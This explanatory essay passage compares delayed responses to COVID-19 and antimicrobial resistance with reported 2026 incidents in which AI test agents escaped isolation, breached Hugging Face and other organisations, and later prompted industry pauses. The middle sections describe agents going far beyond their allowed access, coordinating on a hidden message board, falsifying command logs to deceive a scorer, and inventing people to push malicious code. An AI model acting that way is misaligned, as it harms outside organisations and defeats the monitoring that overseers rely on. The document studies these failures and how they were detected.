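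Waiting for better data is normally sensible, and it can be in an epidemic too if the data come quickly. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* models a government that tightens or loosens restrictions according to the latest counts. In that model, cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to two reduces total cases by 80%, with slightly lighter restrictions on average. Spending on faster tests before an epidemic therefore prevents some of the cases that a lockdown would otherwise have to prevent later.

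### The price of one week in England

Hallett's best-known finding is that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%, if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. The figure matches that in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021). They fitted a model of transmission in homes, hospitals and care homes to English data, then changed the date of the lockdown. In the model, the first wave's 48,600 deaths fell to 25,600 with a lockdown one week earlier and rose to 132,800 with one a week later.

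These are large effects, but smaller than the factor of five that simple doubling implies. Growth had probably begun to slow before 23 March, since the government had advised people to avoid social contact from 16 March and some had started earlier. Knock and colleagues also found that infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown began. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a model that moves the voluntary distancing forward along with the lockdown, and its result is closer to what simple doubling implies. It estimates that confirmed cases would have been 74% lower with a lockdown one week earlier and 93% lower with one two weeks earlier, reductions by factors of about 4 and 14. The lockdown could also have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

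Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson complain that the Inquiry presents speculative modelling as settled fact. They have a point about the wording, since the Inquiry's summary leaves out the range that Knock and colleagues give for the earlier lockdown, 15,900 to 38,400 deaths. Knock and colleagues also warn that locking down sooner could have led to a larger second wave. But even the top of their range is some 10,000 deaths below what happened, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

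Acting early can also make harsher measures unnecessary. Hallett thinks that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even avoided. The lockdowns themselves did serious damage to schooling, mental health and the treatment of other diseases. Hallett also thinks that by late March ministers had no choice but to lock down, and that they were responsible for being in that position.

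The best defence of the ministers is that most warnings are followed by little harm. When the WHO made its first declaration of this kind, for swine flu in 2009, critics accused it of exaggerating a fairly mild disease. Suppose that early measures cost a country £1 billion, and that waiting costs £20 billion if the threat is real and nothing if it isn't. Early measures are then worth taking if the chance that the threat is real is more than one in twenty. A government that follows this rule may act on up to nineteen false alarms for each real threat, and few ministers would keep their jobs after the first five.

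### A disease toll that doubles in 39 years

Unlike the COVID-19 emergency, antimicrobial resistance has no single place or date that marks its start. Bacteria reproduce quickly, and whenever a drug kills most of them, the survivors pass on whatever protected them. Some bacteria can also transfer resistance genes directly to other species. Every course of antibiotics, including those that save lives, adds a little to the problem.

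The most thorough estimates of the toll come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project, published in *The Lancet* in September 2024. The project estimated that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were "attributable" to resistance, meaning they would not have happened if the infection had responded to drugs. It put "associated" deaths, which include everyone who died of a drug-resistant infection whether or not the resistance made the difference, at 4.71 million. If current trends continue, the researchers expect 1.91 million attributable deaths and 8.22 million associated ones in 2050, with 39 million attributable deaths in total between 2025 and 2050.

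A rise from 1.14 to 1.91 million in 29 years is growth of 1.8% a year, or a doubling about every 39 years. In the two weeks it took COVID cases to multiply by 25, the annual toll from resistance would rise by less than 0.1%. A health minister who puts the subject off until after the next election is making a small mistake, and the ministers before and after make the same one.

Annual deaths attributable to resistance were already a little over a million in 1990 and barely changed over the next three decades, because two large trends offset each other. Deaths among children under five fell by more than half, thanks largely to vaccines, cleaner water and better care, while deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80%. As populations age, the second trend will outweigh the first. A reader who looked only at the total would have seen no reason for alarm, like the statistician in the invented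 country where record incomes concealed a falling wage share.

### Eighty years of warnings

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture of December 1945 that doses too small to kill microbes would make them resistant. A British government committee under Michael Swann recommended restricting antibiotics in animal feed in 1969. The WHO published a global strategy against resistance in 2001. In 2013 Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, compared resistance to a ticking time bomb and asked the government to add it to its national register of emergencies. The economist Jim O'Neill, in a review for the British government, then estimated that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050.

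O'Neill's forecast was influential, but the *Lancet* estimates suggest it was too high, at least for deaths that resistance itself causes. Campaigners for action on a diffuse harm are often tempted to use startling forecasts because these get attention, but sceptics can later correct any that prove too high.

States have responded to antimicrobial resistance with plans. The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, adopted a global action plan in 2015, and by 2023, 178 countries had written national ones. Only 11% had given their plan a dedicated budget. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly set a target of cutting deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030, from a baseline of 4.95 million in 2019. It also called for a one-time sum of $100 million, little more than one cent per person in the UN's member states, to help 60% of countries fund their plans by 2030.

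According to the WHO's surveillance report of October 2025, one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 resisted antibiotic treatment, and between 2018 and 2023 resistance rose in more than 40% of the combinations of drug and bacterium that the WHO tracks. The number of countries sending it data grew from 25 in 2016 to 104 in 2023. But nearly half of all countries sent nothing for 2023, and many of those have weak health systems, where resistance is likely to be worst. The biology of resistance is well understood, but data on how many resistant infections occur in particular places are still patchy.

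New antibiotics would help, but doctors rightly keep them in reserve, so the companies that develop them sell very little. The American firm Achaogen won approval for one in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. England has since tried paying companies a fixed annual fee for access to an antibiotic, regardless of how much hospitals use. The idea is good, but one country's health service is too small a customer to sustain the world's supply.

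### Where slow action worked

It would be easy to conclude that nobody acts on a problem without an emergency. Some people have.

In the early 2000s, English hospitals had one of Europe's worst records for MRSA, a bacterium that resists several common antibiotics. The government made them report every MRSA bloodstream infection, published the results for each hospital trust, and in 2004 set a target of halving the national total by 2008, which hospitals met. Newspapers helped by running stories about dirty wards and "superbugs", which made the harm from MRSA visible in a way that the harm from resistance in general has never been. It is uncertain how much the target contributed to the decline. David Wyllie and colleagues found in 2011 that MRSA in Oxfordshire hospitals had begun to decline before the hospitals stepped up infection control, and that only some strains declined.

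The farm figures are harder to attribute to luck. Sales of antibiotics for British livestock have fallen by more than half since 2014, largely through targets that each part of the industry agreed for itself. Danish authorities have monitored both antibiotic use and resistance in animals and people since 1995. Neither effort was prompted by a disaster, but both, like the MRSA campaign, had a regularly published number and an identifiable group of people expected to bring it down.

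The fall in child deaths is a different kind of success, because most of the people responsible were not trying to fight resistance. Their work prevented infections such as pneumonia, so fewer children needed an effective antibiotic.

### Why knowing was not enough

Part of the difference in response was reasonable. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while resistance caused somewhat over two million in the same period. Governments should spend more on a threat that kills more people, and kills them faster. But they should not leave nine out of ten action plans on resistance without a budget, and the difference in deaths does not explain why they do.

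Growth rates explain more of the difference in response. In March 2020 an official could tell the prime minister that London's intensive care beds would be full in 15 days. Nobody can give a comparable warning about resistance, because there is no date after which a decision is too late. Deaths from resistance also often go unrecognized. When a patient dies of a resistant infection after chemotherapy, the family will usually remember the cause as cancer, and the records will often list it that way.

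Incentives also work against controlling antimicrobial resistance. A doctor who prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic reassures the patient but contributes to resistance that harms strangers years later. COVID-19 was partly similar, since young people accepted restrictions mainly to protect older people, but those who fell seriously ill were in hospital within weeks and appeared on the evening news.

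A diffuse failure can therefore persist despite good science, repeated warnings and near-universal agreement that it is harmful, as antimicrobial resistance has. People responding to gradual disempowerment would lack that agreement, since many others would see the loss of influence as progress, and they would have nothing as simple to count as deaths.

### Emergency law and action plans

The formal procedures differ as much as the politics. In 2020, the International Health Regulations required a country to assess an urgent health event within 48 hours and, if it could be an international emergency, to report it to the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. An event qualified if it met at least two of four conditions: it had a serious impact on public health, it was unusual or unexpected, it carried a significant risk of international spread, or it carried a significant risk of travel or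 trade restrictions.

Antimicrobial resistance arguably meets two of these criteria, because its impact is serious and it crosses borders easily. But the rules apply to events, so a hospital outbreak of a new resistant strain might qualify, while a 1.8% rise in deaths is not something an official could report within a day. Governments instead address resistance through action plans they write for themselves and a surveillance network they can choose to join.

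The system for acute health emergencies has gained new powers since COVID-19, though more slowly than its supporters hoped. In June 2024 countries amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which addresses the confusion in February 2020 about what the existing alarm meant. The amendments came into force for most countries in September 2025, but the United States had rejected them that July.

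The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty, which WHO describes as legally binding. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that result. In May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that African states want countries to keep control of the samples and data they provide, and want binding obligations on users from the start. The European Union prefers to link existing laboratories and databases, and fears that rigid contracts would slow research. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that negotiators meeting in September were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment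 to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), from 13 November, repeats the aim of finishing by May 2027. The treaty will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

Almost seven years after the first cases, the treaty that COVID-19 inspired binds no country. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who led the Independent Panel, had already complained about the pace of reform. In *No Time to Gamble* (2024), they blame a lack of political leadership and a quarrelsome international system for the failure to carry out the panel's recommendations in full. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm that draws political attention, evidently does not hold that attention for long.

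National governments can move faster. The UK Government's (2025) progress report on its reforms describes internal plans for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds at which the Cabinet Office takes over the response, and a national pandemic exercise planned for that autumn. It also mentions the first public analysis of 26 chronic risks. The thresholds apply to the catastrophic risks, even though chronic risks are the ones with no obvious point at which to raise the alarm.

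### Bacteria do not plan

The virus that causes COVID-19 and drug-resistant bacteria both evolved in ways that defeated the measures against them, but neither did so intentionally. A resistant strain cannot choose to wait until doctors have used up their last effective drug, or to hide its resistance during laboratory tests, so antimicrobial resistance is only a limited guide to concealed AI failures. Selection offers a partial parallel. Antibiotics leave behind the bacteria that withstand them, and Christiano feared that testing would similarly leave behind the AI systems best at passing tests, though an AI system might also understand the test.

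Calculations of how much an outbreak grows during a delay apply only partly to AI. Epidemiologists could estimate a doubling time for COVID-19 because cases left traces in hospitals whether or not anyone was looking for them, and because biology limited the growth rate. Copies of a runaway AI agent might leave few traces, and they could multiply in minutes and then stop when they ran out of computers, so responders would probably not know what pattern of growth they were facing.

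A slow loss of influence will be even harder to measure than resistance. Researchers disagree about how many deaths to attribute to resistance, but they agree on what counts as a death. There is no equivalent unit for how much say the public has lost, and without one, a government could not set a target like the one for MRSA.

The most serious flaw in the comparison with infectious disease is that nobody depends on MRSA or COVID-19, whereas agencies responding to an AI failure may need the suspect system, or a closely related one, to investigate and keep services going. Antibiotics are a better parallel for this dependence. Surgery, cancer treatment and much of farming rely on them, nearly every use has a good reason behind it, and the harm comes from all the uses together. That is why no country has tried to end resistance by giving up antibiotics, and why the successful efforts have made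 people account for how much they use.

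## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: weeks of missed signals before a visible breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents wrote down their plans, and a team at OpenAI saw some of what they were doing more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI also had far more control over them than a health minister has over a virus, because the agents ran on its own computers and its staff could switch them off.

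The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its public models from hacking so that it could measure what the models could do. It relied on isolation to keep the test safe. The agents had no direct internet access and no permission to talk to each other. They got around both restrictions by exploiting Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages and could reach the internet.

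### Three sightings in six weeks

Most of what outsiders know about the missed signals comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The trouble began in training runs, before the ExploitGym tests. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and soon agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet through Artifactory, relying partly on tips from the board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents going online without permission.

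OpenAI doesn't explain what the team did next. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post it published with the technical report, says only that the leaders who handled a later incident, in July, did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

The second sighting came a month later. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones get a response. Responders traced the sweep to the test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

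Critics have seized on this decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the alert among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. "Missed" is too kind here, because the monitoring tool worked and people investigated what it found. The technical report gives no reason for their advice, but a likely one is that a port sweep looks normal in a hacking test. When an agent is assigned to attack something, its supervisors need to know in advance which attacks are out of bounds, and OpenAI apparently had no escalation threshold that defined them. The European officials who argued over when one more cyberattack becomes a crisis had a similar problem.

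The responders also overlooked the administrator rights, which the agents kept for another eight days. Late on 4 July, a public holiday in the United States, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down. Staff first treated the outage as a fault, but they noticed unusual activity while restoring the service and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July. They then found scripts that could run commands and an unauthorised administrator account.

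They then followed good security practice by taking the service offline, revoking credentials, rebuilding the system, blocking the flaw and reporting it to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. The tests resumed on 7 July.

The repair held for less than two days. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again by another route at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. By that afternoon they had a new message board. The security team had fixed a software flaw, but the agents were still inclined to look for flaws, and some of them came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was running. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, though on 5 July OpenAI was treating the problem purely as a security one.

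The leaders in charge that day did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. The failure was quiet to the people who could have drawn the right conclusion from it, even though others at OpenAI could see it.

### The victim speaks first

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July agents tricked a Hugging Face server into returning some of its secrets. By that afternoon they were running commands on the company's machines.

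Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. It had noticed the attack with the help of a language model that separates real security alerts from the daily noise. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. By then it had also gone to the police. The company did not know which model was behind the attack, and wrongly suggested that it might be a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model without any.

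Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had accessed OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison, gives the date as 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave before publishing its technical report.) By then OpenAI had seen its own agents go online without permission and had just read about a swarm of unidentified agents attacking another company, but nobody there is known to have suggested that the two were connected.

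At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. Over the next five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also took full control of the machine running Artifactory and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, one of these agents solved its task in the intended way, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

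The alert came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI connected it to the Hugging Face breach by luck. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was still reporting an attack by an AI agent framework with no known owner. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

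If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have learned what they had done from the victim or the police, just as victims of earlier intrusions often learned of them from outsiders.

### Fifty-five days

| Event | Date (UTC) | Days since first signal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents go online; a team notices at about the same time | 26 May | 0 |
| Staff investigate an alert and let the test continue | 27 June | 32 |
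| Staff reclassify an outage as a security incident | 5 July | 40 |
| Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face | 11 July | 46 |
| Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 13 July | 48 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 51 |
| OpenAI begins stopping the runs | 19 July | 54 |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | 20 July | 55 |
| OpenAI admits it publicly | 21 July | 56 |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation. The Decoder, writing before the technical report appeared, had put the delay at a week or more.

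OpenAI had a response window of 46 days to keep the agents out of Hugging Face, but it took 54 days to begin containing them, eight days too late. Detection took almost no time, and on 19 July responders needed only hours to start shutting the runs down. The remaining seven weeks count as time for verification and decision, although for most of that period nobody was verifying or deciding anything. In the formula for response time, each step leads to the next, but at OpenAI the process started three times and stopped each time when someone closed the matter or failed to pass it on.

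If staff had reacted to the 27 June alert as they did to the one on 19 July, the runs would have ended two weeks before the breach. That might not have prevented the breach, because the failed repair in early July suggests that agents would have got out again once testing resumed, unless someone had also asked why they were leaving each other notes.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the new monitors read the agents' written reasoning, which was often frank. Some agents noted that an attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. OpenAI already had such monitors on most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but had not extended them to these tests. Still, the on-call staff had an adequate alert on 27 June, and another would have helped only if the person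 who received it had been readier to stop the test.

Hugging Face did much better. It shut the agents out about two days after the first theft of its secrets, over a weekend. Attribution took nine days from the break-in, compared with months for WannaCry and NotPetya. It was quick mainly because OpenAI, which owned the attacking system, asked Hugging Face about the stolen credentials and then admitted responsibility.

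The case is better described as neglect than as either kind of quiet failure, both of which are harder to fix. The agents hid little from people, so it was hardly a concealed failure. It resembles a diffuse failure in that staff saw several parts of it and nobody put them together. But each part was a plain breach of the rules, and once OpenAI knew the full story, nobody argued that it was harmless.

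### What seven hundred agents were after

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's tests had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the public was already using a version of that model.

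The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions by the agents over two and a half days. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its computing clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories, some private data and many passwords and keys, including ones for the company's internal network and messaging system. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets its users rely on. On their way into Hugging Face, the agents also broke into an application a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account on another service to store files.

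They did all this to pass a test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible. This group accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers, the motive news reports usually give.

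OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The break-in gained the agents nothing, because they could have submitted the flags they already had.

The agents were less unified than these numbers suggest. They got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and crashed their own runs. A few refused to take part and wrote that the attack was clearly unethical. But when the attack started, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. One agent had decided that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real system, then changed its mind when another agent posted "GO".

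### What OpenAI's account leaves out

Executives at other AI companies were demanding details within three days of the admission, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI promised a report without giving a date. In the report, which arrived after five weeks, OpenAI is candid about some embarrassing matters, above all the decision of 27 June, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* rightly presents the timeline of missed signals as the interesting part.

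The account traces the agents' actions to the minute but doesn't explain why on-call staff thought the test could continue, whom the team in May told, or who had the authority to stop it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. It accepts slightly different degrees of blame in its two documents of 26 August. In the technical report, it says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the blog post it says they "should have".

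METR's review can't fill these gaps, because OpenAI limited its scope. The review covered 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the sighting in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July, and nearly all the transcripts that METR read date from 7 July or later. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, its planned remedies, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The history of the missed signals therefore depends on OpenAI's own account. That account is probably accurate, since a company has little reason to invent an alert that it ignored, but it may leave out other alerts.

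The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their own actions, and the two reports seem to conflict on whether they succeeded. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record show one command while it ran another. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different records from the ones METR received, but neither report says so.

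All the falsification METR found was small in scale and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. This is only mildly reassuring, because a technique for deceiving a scorer could also deceive a human investigator, and METR acknowledges that it might have missed subtler cases. METR also had far too much material to read, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied to it, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

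METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the text. METR admits that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again when making some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. METR still had more access than outside investigators of an AI company usually get.

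### What other developers found when they looked

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic staff had found three incidents in which versions of the company's model Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

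The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly three to four months. Two of the three victims had detected nothing when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. If OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident, these might never have been discovered.

Anthropic had told these agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the tests, the internet was in fact open, so the agents did not break out of anything. In one incident, an agent published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real computers downloaded and ran it in about an hour. The agent had considered whether the site might be real but convinced itself that it was not. In another, an older model realised that its target was probably a real company and carried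 on. The newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it had already broken in.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That view is reasonable for the agent that believed what it had been told, but somewhat too lenient on the one that carried on.

Meta disclosed a breach next, on 5 August, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Another misconfigured test by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and the model had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service. Irregular said this was exactly the problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026), which suggests that one disclosure may have helped to uncover the next. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account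 once it had the facts, so its first statements do not show how long the breach had gone unnoticed. Google was even slower, but it eventually confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, again in a test by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute detected its own incident much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A volunteer maintainer recognised the deception and refused.

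The misbehaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent had used Tor to try to get around a restriction. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had been watching the test itself, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone undetected for longer.

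Ten runs in 122 is 8%, far above Anthropic's rate, but the two figures measure different things. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off the misuse filters, and errors in the instructions led some agents to treat the task as impossible within the rules. It also counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic was looking for break-ins.

The timing is more troubling than the rate. The institute's agents started misbehaving four days after OpenAI's admission had made headlines, in a test with an open internet connection and no live monitoring. The institute says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Although it specialises in this danger, its staff changed the arrangement only after an alarm of their own.

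### Loss of control, or a leak that someone could plug?

From 8 to 19 July, hundreds of AI agents did things that no human had asked for or knew about, on computers belonging to several organisations. This meets the definition of loss of control in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. The European definition is harder to apply because OpenAI could no longer reliably direct its agents but could still shut them down, and did so on the day it decided to.

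The incident falls well short of the strict definition of loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and says that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible, which implies that this wasn't quite one. "Bounded loss of control" seems the right name, because "failure of containment" would leave out that the agents went looking for weaknesses. The latter term better fits Anthropic's case, in which someone left access open.

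The incident stayed limited largely because the agents depended on OpenAI's machines and had modest goals. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack on Hugging Face weakened when its main coordinators disappeared. OpenAI's report describes no attempt by the agents to copy their own model to outside servers. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A system with the goal of surviving could have used the same access, and the credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, very differently.

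Shutting everything down also took longer than stopping the first runs. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. It had already seen a failure outlast the agents that began it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had come across key material and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to make themselves administrators again.

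## After the 2026 incidents: what visible failures led companies and governments to do

By 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the summer's incidents prompted the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Some people who work on AI safety had been expecting such a moment, and hoped that a "warning shot", a survivable failure frightening enough to change minds, would bring the regulation that arguments alone had not.

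### What disasters do to policy

Political scientists have a less hopeful account. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The Hugging Face breach fits this definition well, but a diffuse failure hardly fits because it has no date or particular victim.

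Birkland found that an event leads to more change when organised people are ready to use it. American earthquake scientists and engineers press for better preparation after each earthquake, but he found no comparable lobby for hurricanes. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Such a "policy window" soon closes, which favours proposals already written. A disaster rarely opens the window by itself, and has more effect if it confirms an existing worry or if similar events follow.

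Attention also fades. In 1972 Anthony Downs described how alarm about a problem gives way to boredom once people see what solving it would require. The measures that survive are often designed to prevent a repeat of the last disaster. After a man tried to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight in December 2001, American airports eventually made passengers take off their shoes, and kept the rule until 2025. Checking shoes could not reveal the bomb that another man hid in his underwear in 2009.

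Christiano doubted that people would accept sacrifices without a warning shot. The hope that one would be enough to persuade them assumes much more, and the months after July 2026 are a test of that assumption.

### The companies stopped first

OpenAI paused training on some of its models for two weeks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause. Axios also reported that the company was still holding back other work on 26 August, including the release of a model called Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices.

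OpenAI also introduced monitoring tools designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If nobody can resolve an alert in that time, the tools trigger an automatic pause. OpenAI lacked this kind of escalation threshold in June, and adding one is a clear improvement. The pause protects against slow responses, but it might not have changed what happened on 27 June, because the on-call staff resolved that alert by deciding that the test could continue.

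In early September, Anthropic said it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. It tied the pause to two incidents reported in late July, including the one at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human, and it cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It has also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but it began doing so in April, so the July disclosures cannot have been the original reason.

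On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported faults, more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, resemble the behaviour of the agents in July, but OpenAI cited the new model's own test results rather than that earlier behaviour. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

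Anthropic's latest step is the hardest to classify. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing, "This delay was not due to any safety or security incidents." The stated purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

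Yet the incidents did influence Amodei's general view. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes a 12 September essay in which Amodei said he now wanted the industry to slow down, both because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because of the Hugging Face breach. The breach could have changed his mind about slowing down without triggering the delay months later, which would make the delay at most an indirect response to it.

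Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

These pauses were voluntary, and each company chose when to end its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. Nolan adds that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers to each other. Their pauses are therefore good evidence that the incidents alarmed them, but weaker evidence of what they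 would do if a pause became expensive.

### Old laws, new questions

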